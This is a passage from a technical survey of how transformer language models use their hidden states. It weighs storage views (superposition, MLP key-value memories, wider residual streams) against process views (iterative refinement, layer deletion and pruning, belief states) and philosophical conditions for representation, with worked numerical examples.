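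If all the directions had to be at right angles, a state of $d$ numbers could hold only $d$ features. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use directions that are only nearly at right angles, which allows many more. The presence of one feature then changes the reading of another, but this interference stays low as long as few features are active at once.

Suppose a state of two numbers has to represent three features: the text is about furniture, it is in French, and it is inside a quotation. Their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Reading each feature with its own direction gives these results:

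| Active features | State | Furniture | French | Quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Furniture, French | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature active, the interference is negative, and a ReLU removes it. With two active, the readings are positive for the right features but at half strength. With all three active, the directions cancel, and the state is the same as when none are active.

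Elhage, Hume and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. They trained networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover it. With five features in two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features occurred. When they were always active, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was active only 5% of the time, it arranged all five as a regular pentagon. A feature's share of a dimension is

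$$D_i = \frac{\|a_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat{a}_i \cdot a_j)^2}$$

where $\hat{a}_i$ is $a_i$ scaled to length one. This comes to 2/3 for the triangle above and 2/5 for the pentagon. Networks without the final ReLU never used superposition, because they had no way to filter out the interference. These are very small networks trained on artificial data, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results carry over to real models.

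Interference is much weaker in a large space. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.016, where 1 means the directions are identical. If 20 other features are active at full strength, their combined interference with a reading is typically about 0.07.

Garg and colleagues prove limits on this kind of storage. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, roughly $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough to read every feature linearly, and the minimum isn't much lower. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but doubling the number active at once requires about four times as many dimensions. If any method of decoding is allowed, about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough, so doubling $k$ only about doubles the requirement. A state can therefore contain a feature that the next layer can't read in a single linear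 step.

The proof also shows that two features can have similar directions $a_i$ and $a_j$ without interfering. Interference depends on the overlap between the reading vector of one feature and the representation vector of another. The best direction for a probe can therefore differ from the best direction for steering.

Evidence that large models use superposition is less direct. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites the millions of interpretable features that researchers extracted from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with sparse autoencoders, far more than the number of dimensions in its hidden states. But researchers choose the size of an autoencoder's dictionary, so the count doesn't establish how many features the model distinguishes.

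### MLP layers as key-value memories

Another version of the storage view concerns the weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that the MLPs store a model's general knowledge. Leaving out constant terms, they write the MLP as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = f(xK^\top)V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

where $x$ is the input, $f$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and $K$ and $V$ are the two weight matrices. Each row $k_i$ of $K$ is a key, which detects a pattern in the input, and the matching row $v_i$ of $V$ is the value that the MLP adds when it finds the pattern. (These are separate from the keys and values in attention.) In the running example, a key could respond when the signals for "ta" and "ble" are both present, and its value could point in the "table" direction.

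Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, found the 25 text beginnings that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as a shared last word. In layers 10 to 16, more of them concerned meaning, such as one key's texts all being about television shows.

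The evidence for the values was weaker. Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to each value and checked whether its top token matched the token that followed the key's strongest example. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. The rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most values still failed the test. One possible reason for the low rate in the lower layers is that they use different directions from the unembedding.

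An MLP also doesn't look up one entry at a time. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the top token of the combined output differed from the top token of every single value. Geva and colleagues therefore describe the output as a composition of memories. (Whether such a composition counts as retrieving a fact or constructing it is the subject of a later section.)

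The thesis remains influential, though somewhat changed. *MuEdit* (2026), which presents a method for changing facts in a trained model, treats the whole list of activations $f(xK^\top)$ as one key and the MLP's whole output as one value. An edit then changes the second matrix so that a given key produces a new value. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) counts work on editing and reverse engineering as strong evidence that MLPs store facts. It also cites several studies in which the number of facts a trained model could store grew with its size at the best rate theory allows. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, lists a competing hypothesis that attention matters more for storing knowledge. *MemoryLLM* (2026) objects that the inputs to the keys already mix in context from the whole text, so researchers have to search large amounts of data to find what a key detects.

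Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the MLP's own keys and values with learned dictionaries. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, probes predicted properties of a text with 84.6% accuracy from a sparse autoencoder's features and 82.7% from the MLP's own. The model's own units did almost as well as units trained to be interpretable, but this seems to give the key-value thesis only limited support, because a transformer with random weights reached 79.8% on the same test. Most of either score is therefore not evidence of anything the model learned.

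### Wider residual streams

If the stream is a memory and its space is scarce, a model with more space should do better. Hyper-connections, the parallel streams of the DeepSeek-V4 update, are a partial test of this. They enlarge the state but leave the sublayers the same size. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) points out that the larger state therefore requires little extra computation.

The reported gains fit the prediction. *xHC* (2026) says that a single stream limits the flow of information between layers and that parallel streams significantly improve pre-training. Unrestricted mixing between the streams can make training unstable, so *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced the constraint on the mixing matrix described earlier. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a full language model, describes a modified version with four streams. However, hyper-connections also add learned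 routing, so the gains might not come from the extra storage.

Studies of what the streams contain give less support to the memory reading. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) found that most of the signal and most of the interpretable features ended up in one dominant stream, and that the models behaved more like single-stream models. Initializing the streams differently from one another reduced this dominance and improved performance, which suggests that the extra space is useful but ordinary training doesn't fill it.

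In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested the streams causally in a four-stream model with 781 million parameters. They set two streams to zero at one layer, measured how much the model's predictions changed, and then restored one of the two. Averaged over the layers, restoring a single stream undid 58% to 84% of the change, depending on the pair. They found no case in which two streams were useful only together. So the streams held largely overlapping information, but some mattered more than others. When streams 1 and 3 were both missing, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the change and restoring stream 1 undid 67%.

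Streams can hold different content if they are trained to. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026) added parallel streams to an existing document search model and trained it to match documents both by their words and by their meaning. When both tasks used all the streams, the streams stayed very similar at every layer. When each task had its own streams, the two groups diverged in the last few layers. With two streams, separating the tasks raised average search quality from 0.431 to 0.449, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original single-stream model, trained on both tasks, scored 0.432, so adding a second stream helped only when the tasks were separated. The gain remained with mixing between streams switched off, so it came from where the sublayers read and wrote.

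These results support the claim that layers communicate by reading from and writing to the stream, but they don't show that a model given more memory will use it to store more. Attention Residuals, which let a layer weight the outputs of earlier layers separately, come closer to a literal memory because each output remains available in its original form. This property of the design can't show how a model with a single running sum uses its stream.

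### Unstable dictionaries and curved features

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same hidden states often learn different features, which is evidence against the view that a hidden state contains a definite set of stored features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each autoencoder learned about 131,000 features from an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the set of features an autoencoder learns is a useful way to divide up the space, but that researchers shouldn't treat it as a complete list of the features the model uses.

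In a partial reply, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with a dictionary of about 16,000 features, on GPT-2's hidden states after layer 7. They counted a feature as recurring in another dictionary if its cosine similarity to a feature there was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Most features recurred in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none.

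Removing the unstable features from the reconstructed states also harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Many of the unstable features responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Although the individual entries changed from run to run, together they covered much the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that the autoencoders found the same region and divided it differently. This agreement is reassuring, but it leaves a lot undetermined because the region's effective dimension was about 60% of the whole space.

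Features that need more than one dimension could explain part of the instability. Engels and colleagues argue in the title of a 2025 paper, cited in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026), that "not all language model features are one-dimensionally linear". If a model arranged the days of the week in a circle, moving forward one day would be a rotation of about 51 degrees, and no single direction would represent the day. One dictionary could cover the circle with three entries at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with entries at 60, 180 and 300. Both could rebuild every day exactly, but the closest entries from the two dictionaries would have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so the test above would find no match.

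Holders of the storage view can accept such features, because a point on a circle has two coordinates and a later layer can read each of them linearly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues similarly write that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features. But if a researcher may redefine the features whenever a direction fails to fit, the hypothesis no longer rules much out. A safer version of the view is that content is stored in subspaces, which may have several dimensions, and that a dictionary entry need not correspond to one stored item.

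### Memory as a metaphor

"Memory" may also be the wrong word. Computer memory keeps each item at its own address, and storing one item doesn't alter another. A hidden state has no addresses, its features interfere with one another, and it exists for one position at one layer. Elhage and colleagues use the word cautiously, writing that dimensions of the residual stream become "something like 'memory' or 'bandwidth'". Bandwidth is the capacity of a channel, which doesn't have to keep a message after delivering it.

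The storage view makes predictions that don't depend on the word "storage". If layer 5 stores "table" for later use, the same reading vector should recover it at layer 6 and at layer 20, and removing it should change the output of the layers that read it.

The first prediction is weak evidence on its own, because anything written to a running sum stays there until something cancels it, whether or not a later layer uses it. For the same reason, recovering the input exactly from a late state, which a later section examines, wouldn't show that the model keeps the input as a memory. Active deletion would be more informative, because it would mean that training has shaped what stays in the stream. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some neurons and heads clear out old content, but they have only hints of this so far. Besides the neurons described earlier, they found attention heads that attend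 mainly to the current token and seem to write the negative of what they read there.

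## The view that hidden states are steps in a process

The update equation also describes a point moving through space. The embedding sets its starting position, each layer moves it, and the unembedding turns its final position into scores. A hidden state is then one position along the point's path, and what it represents depends on the layers that follow.

In the invented two-layer model, layer 1 left the state (1, 2, 0) at "ble". Layer 2 turned it into (0, 2, 3), so the model predicted "cloth". With different weights in layer 2, the same state could have led to "legs". If $G_l$ is everything the model does after layer $l$, and the earlier positions are held fixed, then the output is $G_l(h_l)$. Two models with different $G_l$ can therefore produce different outputs from the same vector. A supporter of the process view concludes that the vector has no content apart from $G_l$. This is most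 convincing when a layer writes a correction to an estimate, because a correction such as "slightly less" means nothing without the estimate.

If this view is right, a layer should mostly adjust what earlier layers have begun, and the model should still work if one of its many adjustments is removed.

### From residual networks to language models

The idea is older than the transformer. Residual networks, introduced in 2015, add each layer's output to its input, as transformers do. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed that successive layers within a group refine estimates of the same features instead of each computing a new representation. They argued that the popular account of deep learning, in which each layer computes more abstract features than the last, is incomplete. "Unrolled" means that the network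 works like a loop with each pass written out as a separate layer.

*Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017) puts the idea into mathematics. Let $F_j(h_j)$ be what the next block adds to the state $h_j$, and let $\mathcal{L}(h_j)$ be the loss if the network made its prediction directly from $h_j$. If the additions are small, then

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}$$

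Training lowers the loss on the left, which pushes the sum on the right below zero. So each layer's addition to the hidden state tends to point in a direction that reduces the loss. This resembles gradient descent, except that it changes the hidden state while the weights stay fixed.

Only the sum has to be negative, so a single layer can still raise the loss. Suppose "cloth" is the correct next token in the invented example. The logit lens gave it probabilities of 0.21, 0.09 and 0.71 at the three stages, so the loss $-\ln p$ is 1.55, 2.41 and 0.35. A model like this is not refining one prediction from start to finish. Layer 1 moved the state away from the right prediction because it was working out the current word, which layer 2 may then have needed.

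*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar tension between two hypotheses about language models. The iterative inference hypothesis is that each layer incrementally shapes the next-token distribution, while the circuit hypothesis is that particular components have specialized roles, such as attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and repeat what followed it.

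### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues tested how much a model depends on each layer by deleting one layer at a time or swapping two neighbouring layers. They did this to every layer of four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, without retraining.

A swap tests whether neighbouring layers depend on each other's writes. If the layers add $F$ and $G$, the final states in the normal and the swapped order are

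$$h + F(h) + G(h + F(h)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad h + G(h) + F(h + G(h))$$

Applying layers $F$ and $G$ in either order gives the same result if what each layer adds to the hidden state doesn't depend on whether the other has gone first. In a strict assembly line, where $G$ works on what $F$ has just made, swapping them would ruin the result.

The models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that some neighbouring layers work largely independently. The ends of the network were much more fragile. Deleting or swapping the first layer severely damaged every model's predictions, spreading them over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, so without it the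 later layers receive states unlike those in training.

They proposed four stages to explain the pattern, drawing on further measurements in the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi families:

| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines nearby tokens into words and names | Damage to the first layer is catastrophic, and early attention favours nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds features of meaning | Probes for a word's sense improve, while the logit lens remains uncertain about the next token |
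| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that raise the scores of specific tokens appear from about the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Removes obsolete features and adjusts confidence | Neurons that lower scores dominate the last layers, where MLP writes also grow |

The word-sense probes had to detect whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Their accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then fell. For the third stage, Lad and colleagues tried to predict from 32 neurons whether the next token would end in "-ing". Groups of neurons predicted this more accurately than any single neuron, and sometimes more accurately than the model's own output, so the information was spread across many neurons that each contributed a little.

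The evidence for the last stage is less clear. In some Pythia models, the predictions read out by the logit lens became less certain in the final layers, so these layers may sometimes make a prediction less sharp. The results are averages over many tokens, and individual tokens may go through the stages at different layers. Lad and colleagues offer the scheme as a hypothesis. It combines refinement with specialized roles, since layers within a stage do overlapping work but the stages do different work.

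### Three phases in the geometry

In May 2026, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, proposed a division into three phases. They used eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families. For every layer they trained a tuned lens and wrote its matrix as $I + A_l$, where the identity matrix $I$ leaves the state as it is and $A_l$ is the correction. A singular value decomposition of $A_l$ then gives the directions in the state that the lens corrects most strongly. The top $k$ of these directions span what Lombardo and colleagues call the predictive readout subspace. They compare the subspaces of neighbouring layers through the angles $\theta_r$ between them:

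$$\text{similarity}_l = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k}\cos\theta_r$$

The similarity score ranges from 0 for subspaces at right angles to 1 for identical subspaces. With $k = 1$, two lines 60 degrees apart score 0.5. The similarity rises across the layers, levels off and then falls, and Lombardo and colleagues place the phase boundaries where it levels off and where it starts to fall.

They call the first phase, on average the first 20% of the layers, "Seeding Multiplexing". The states of different tokens spread over more and more directions, which they interpret as the model writing several candidate next tokens in superposition. In "Hoisting Overriding", the next 59%, the subspace spanned by these directions hardly moves, and one candidate becomes stronger relative to the others. In the last 21%, "Focal Convergence", the updates that layers add to the states become up to ten times larger and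 concentrate on a few directions. The logit lens now gives the model's final token in 30–50% of cases, compared with 3–10% in the middle phase. In deeper models, the middle phase is longer, while the first and last phases are only slightly longer.

The two schemes are most similar in how they describe the end of the network, where Lad and colleagues and Lombardo and colleagues both find large MLP writes that put the prediction into a form the unembedding can use. Both also find that the nature of the hidden state changes in the early layers, and that a long middle stretch follows in which the logit lens shows little progress. They differ on when prediction starts. Lad and colleagues put it near the midpoint, while Lombardo and colleagues find candidate tokens from the first layer onwards, because their lens already ranks the model's final prediction first there in at least 20% of cases.

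That early score may reflect the lens more than the model, because a lens trained on 226 million tokens can learn which token tends to follow which, even from a state that still mostly identifies the current token. The number of phases also depends partly on the method, which sets one boundary in each half of the curve and so returns three phases for any model. Simple curves with a single hump fit the data well, but a gradual change could also produce such a curve. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they made no interventions.

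### The residual stream as a dynamical system

A dynamical system is a state together with a rule for how it changes. Neuroscientists use this framework to study how the activity of a population of neurons evolves, without assigning a meaning to each neuron. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) apply the framework to Llama 3.1 8B, with depth in place of time. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, before the attention sublayer and before the MLP sublayer in each of the model's 32 layers. This gives 64 steps per passage, each a vector of 4,096 numbers.

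Most of the state's 4,096 numbers were close to zero in the lowest layers and grew steadily in magnitude with depth, usually keeping their sign. Fernando and Guitchounts also correlated each number's values across the passages at one step with its values at the next. The correlations were above 0.8 even in early layers and mostly rose with depth. The distance the state moved per step stayed roughly constant at first and increased most in the last third of the model.

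Fernando and Guitchounts find the high correlations surprising because the axes of the residual stream have no special meaning. But each number at one step is its previous value plus a write, so some correlation is built in. If the write is independent of the previous value and $r$ times as variable, the correlation is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}$$

With $r = 0.75$, the correlation is 0.8. So a layer could add an unrelated quantity to a number, with three-quarters of that number's existing spread, and still produce the observed correlation. High correlation shows that writes are small relative to the state. Refinement requires this, but a memory with many small additions would also produce it.

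A better test of the process view is to disturb a state and see whether it recovers. In a system with an attractor, nearby paths converge on the same point or route. Fernando and Guitchounts reduced the states to their two main directions of variation, moved the state to various points in that plane, and followed it through the next layers. In the original paper, the state recovered best after changes at layers 7, 15 and 23, while changes at layer 0 often sent it far from its usual path. In the shorter conference version, they report a pull back towards the starting point at layers 0 and 7 but not at later layers. They call this result preliminary and leave out their original claim that individual numbers trace "unstable periodic orbits".

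The two accounts conflict on layer 0. The intervention was also drastic, since rebuilding a state from two directions discards everything else in it. The word "attractor" fits an ordinary transformer only loosely because each layer applies a different rule.

### Belief states

A model's computation also moves from one token to the next. Belief-state geometry describes what a hidden state should contain at each token. It starts from a hidden Markov process, which has a hidden condition that changes at random and produces one visible symbol at each step. The belief state is the probability of each hidden condition given the symbols so far. It contains all the information that past symbols give about future ones.

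Suppose a text is always in one of two modes, furniture or arithmetic, and produces only the tokens "chair" and "number". In furniture mode, 80% of tokens are "chair"; in arithmetic mode, 20% are. After each token the mode stays the same with probability 0.9. Let $b$ be the probability that the next token comes from furniture mode. When the token turns out to be "chair", Bayes' rule gives a new probability for the mode that produced it, and a second step allows for a change of mode:

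$$\hat{b} = \frac{0.8\,b}{0.8\,b + 0.2\,(1-b)}, \qquad b' = 0.9\,\hat{b} + 0.1\,(1-\hat{b})$$

Starting from $b = 0.5$, the token "chair" raises the probability of furniture mode to 0.8, and the chance that the mode then changes lowers it to 0.74. The probability that the next token is also "chair" is $0.8 \times 0.74 + 0.2 \times 0.26$, or about 0.64. If the next token is "number" instead, the belief drops to 0.43. The same two tokens in the opposite order give 0.57, so the belief depends on the order of the tokens as well as on how many times each appears.

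With two modes, every possible belief is a point on a line from 0 to 1, and with three it is a point in a triangle. The hypothesis is that a linear map can recover this point from a trained transformer's hidden states. Researchers can test this by training a model on a process with known probabilities, computing the correct belief after every token, and fitting a linear regression from hidden states to beliefs. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* (Shai, Riechers and colleagues, 2024) reports a positive result in its title, and Lombardo and colleagues cite it as evidence that the residual stream encodes such shapes. They also cite Gurnee and colleagues' 2026 work on a counting task, in which transformers build and manipulate low-dimensional curved surfaces.

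A belief state can contain more than the next-token prediction. For example, a third mode, catalogue, might produce "chair" 80% of the time, as furniture does, but seldom last beyond one token. Moving probability from furniture to catalogue would then leave the next-token prediction unchanged but change the prediction for the token after it. If a regression can separate the two modes in the hidden state, the state must contain information about more than the next token.

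Belief states support part of the process view, because two histories are equivalent when they imply the same predictions about the future. But a belief that can be extracted with a linear map also looks like stored content. The formula for updating beliefs also doesn't describe how a transformer computes them. Attention can use all the earlier positions at once, so the model may compute each belief afresh over several layers instead of updating the previous one.

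### Whether models use their depth

If each layer advances a computation, a harder problem should need more layers, and later steps of the solution should occur in later layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this pattern in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models and did not find it.

They first compared each write with the state it was added to, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics problems. Relative to the state, writes were much smaller in the second half of the model, apart from the last few layers. Their direction changed as well. After the earliest layers, most writes in the first half pointed partly against the existing state, and most in the second half pointed along it. Csordás and colleagues read this as a change from erasing features to strengthening them. That would be evidence of the active deletion that Elhage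 and colleagues could only suspect, but Csordás and colleagues caution that superposition makes the measure hard to interpret. (Lombardo and colleagues measured the same angle without its sign, so their results can't settle the matter.)

Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what later layers added to the hidden state. These additions changed a lot when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model and little when it was in the second half, although the current prediction changed about as much in both cases. Skipping second-half layers only at earlier positions had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few layers near the top. So the second half of this model seems to make many separate adjustments to the current prediction, which is close to what Greff and colleagues proposed.

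The results for the first half fit the process view less well. Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later computation. The score didn't rise when mathematics problems were harder or when questions required the model to combine more facts. They also trained linear maps from the states of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to those of a 14-billion-parameter one. Each layer of the small model best predicted the layer at the same relative depth in the large one, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers.

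Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached similar conclusions for Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of layers that did effective work stayed stable as models grew and did not increase on harder tasks. It was also no higher in models trained to write long chains of reasoning, and Hu and colleagues infer that these models reason better because they write more tokens. If so, much of the process would run through the text, with each new token starting another pass through all the layers.

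### Models that repeat their layers

A looped model runs the same layers several times, so its state goes through repeated applications of one rule. Suppose each pass moves the state halfway to a target. The remaining error is 1/512 of the original after nine passes and 1/1,024 after ten, so losing one pass hardly matters. Later passes also shrink the effect of any disturbance to the state, and the model can run more passes on a harder problem. The target is an attractor in the exact sense, since each pass moves the state closer to it and a state that reaches it stays there.

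Csordás and colleagues tested whether training produces such behaviour by comparing a standard transformer with MoEUT, which shares its layers across depth, at 244 million parameters on generated mathematics problems. They replaced one token's state at one layer with an uninformative average and observed how late in the network the replacement still affected the answer. On the four problems they examined, MoEUT used more of its depth than the standard transformer did, and the amount varied more with the problem.

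The training objective also mattered. A language model normally learns to predict every token, including the unpredictable tokens of a question. When Csordás and colleagues trained the models to predict only the answers, both used more layers on the answer. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, MoEUT's accuracy rose from 36% to 63% and the standard transformer's from 41% to 48%. So sharing layers without changing the objective did not help on this test.

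Four problems and one small model size are weak evidence, but the comparison bears on proposals to let models "think" by looping over hidden states instead of writing text. Csordás and colleagues point out that looping could help if the standard architecture keeps depth fixed, but would fail if the cause is the objective of predicting all text. Their results suggest that both contribute.

### Whether every layer is a necessary step

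The deletion experiments seem to pose a problem for the process view. If a model can keep up to 95% of its predictions without a layer, that layer doesn't look like a necessary step in the computation.

The damage looks small partly because it is measured by agreement on single tokens. If every token had an independent 95% chance of staying the same, a 100-token answer would stay unchanged only 0.6% of the time. Many of the changes would be harmless, but one wrong digit can make a calculation wrong. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the effects of removing layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, with the same multiple-choice test scored in different ways. When the score was based on the probabilities of the given options, only removing the first few layers lowered it much. When the model had to write out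 its answer, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops. On school mathematics problems, removing a single layer of Qwen3-8B could lower accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

This is compatible with the finding that late layers barely affect later positions. Csordás and colleagues kept the text fixed, so skipping a layer could not change which token came next. When a model writes its own text, a late layer can change the chosen token, which then affects every later position.

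Accumulated errors don't fully explain the damage from removing layers. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing one layer near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B sharply reduced accuracy, even though there was no earlier output that could contain errors. Removing layer 23 of a Qwen 2.5 model caused many more unbalanced parentheses in code. Summaries of news articles, by contrast, remained mostly stable. So a layer can be unnecessary for most tokens but essential for a few, and an average over ordinary text will hide this.

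Removing certain layers sharply reduces performance, which suggests that those layers perform specialized steps in an otherwise redundant process. If all the layers were only refining the same estimate, removing any one should do modest damage that its neighbours could make up for.

Models trained for long reasoning may have less of this redundancy. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) compares such a model with an ordinary instruction-following one after removing 20% of each model's layers. The ordinary model's performance on generation tasks fell by about 7% or less with the best of four methods for choosing the layers, while the reasoning model's fell by more than 42% with every method.

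Retraining a model after removing layers restores only some of its lost performance. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from several models and trained the pruned models on answers from the intact ones. Llama 3.1 8B regained about 90% of its original performance on classification tasks, but only 63% on tasks that require writing. In a test more favourable to recovery, they retrained all the weights of pruned models on the same kind of mathematics problems used in the evaluation. Llama rose from 0.9% to 51.5% correct, well short of the intact model's 79.3%. The remaining layers did not easily compensate for the missing ones, though Shrestha and colleagues don't claim that full recovery is impossible with more data and computing power.

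## The view that a state represents only what the model uses

Harding (2023) points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that machine-learning researchers often use "representation" as a synonym for "intermediate activation". In that sense, every hidden state is a representation, whatever the model does with it. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more narrowly. For them, a state represents a property only if the representation helps explain what the system does.

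The philosopher William Ramsey objects that if every causal step between a network's input and its output counts as a representation, then the word means only "causally relevant to the processing", and saying that a language model has representations is trivial. In response, Yetman (2025) proposes four stricter conditions in *Representation in large language models*. On the process view, what a vector represents depends on the layers that follow it, and researchers can use Yetman's conditions to test that dependence.

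### Vehicle and content

The vehicle of a representation is the thing that does the representing, and the content is what it stands for. The vehicle of a paper map of Toronto is ink on paper, and its content is the layout of the streets. In the running example, the vector (1, 2, 0) is a vehicle, and "the current word is table" might be part of its content. This simplifies Harding's definition, in which the vehicle is the whole pattern of vectors that a model produces over many inputs, since one vector alone can't show how the vectors vary with the input.

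Different models can represent the same content along different directions in their hidden states. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three one-layer transformers, from different random starting weights, on sequences from the same four-state random process. Each model's 64-number hidden state contained a three-dimensional subspace that was enough for its predictions, and removing that subspace reduced accuracy to chance. The three subspaces lay almost at right angles to one another, which is unsurprising because nothing in training fixes which directions a model uses. After linear matching, however, their contents correlated at about 0.99, which suggests that the models represented the same thing.

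A hidden state moved into another model doesn't always keep its effect. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained small networks to translate one model's hidden states into another's. For three pairs of models, the translated state identified the right question from 20 candidates 45–50% of the time. But when the translated states were inserted during text generation, they moved the output towards the right question in only one pair. This happened in 23% of 30 trials, compared with none in the control. Cárdenas Piepereit describes this as a transfer of the vehicle and not of meaning. The positive result is barely significant. The other two pairs are more informative, because translated states that closely matched the target model's own states still had no detectable effect.

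### Yetman's four conditions

According to Yetman, an internal state $R$ of a system $S$ represents a feature $z$ if it meets all four of these conditions:

| Condition | Requirement | How a map of Toronto could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | $R$ carries information about $z$ | Its lines have no relation to the streets |
| Exploitability | $S$ can use that information | Its owner can use it only to soak up spilled milk |
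| Behavior | Using the information enables robust behavior related to $z$ | It helps on one trip and on no other |
| Role | $R$ plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behavior | It stays in a drawer while its owner follows road signs |

The first condition uses mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

$H(X)$ is the entropy of $X$, the average surprise at learning its value, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the entropy that remains once $Y$ is known. Suppose $X$ is whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and half the subjects are plural. Then $H(X)$ is 1 bit. If a reading of the hidden state is correct 90% of the time for both singular and plural subjects, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reading carries 0.53 bits of information about $X$.

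Any mutual information above zero satisfies Yetman's condition, so the condition excludes very little. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, cite a proof that, under a weak assumption, a model's hidden states contain as much information as the original sentence. Mutual information is also symmetric. Smoke carries as much information about fire as fire does about smoke, so the other conditions have to determine which one represents the other.

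Exploitability requires that the system's behavior can depend on the state in a way that fits its content. Yetman takes a successful small linear probe as evidence of this, because a large network can learn anything that a small one can. He compares this to a scavenger hunt in which an adult should manage any clue that a child can follow. But a trained model's weights are fixed, and they may not read the direction that the probe found. If "can" covers what the model could do after more training, then almost everything a linear probe detects is exploitable. If it covers only the present weights, researchers have to change the state and observe the output. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly separates the formation of a representation from its use. (A later section covers experiments that test the two separately.)

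The behavior condition requires the behavior to be robust, meaning that small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt it, but the behavior doesn't have to succeed. For example, someone who aligns a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but the map still represents Toronto.

Under the role condition, a state doesn't represent everything it carries information about. A map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but its owner doesn't use that information, so the map doesn't represent the ink.

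Yetman offers the conditions as jointly sufficient but takes no position on whether they are necessary, so a state that fails one might still represent something. The claim that a state represents only what the model uses is stronger, because it requires use to be necessary. Harding includes use among her criteria, but she calls them building blocks for a theory rather than necessary and sufficient conditions, though she thinks experimenters can treat them as necessary and sufficient in practice.

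### The number of a subject

In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", the verb has to agree with "boy", not the nearer "keys". A model that reliably chooses "goes" must somehow track whether the subject is singular or plural.

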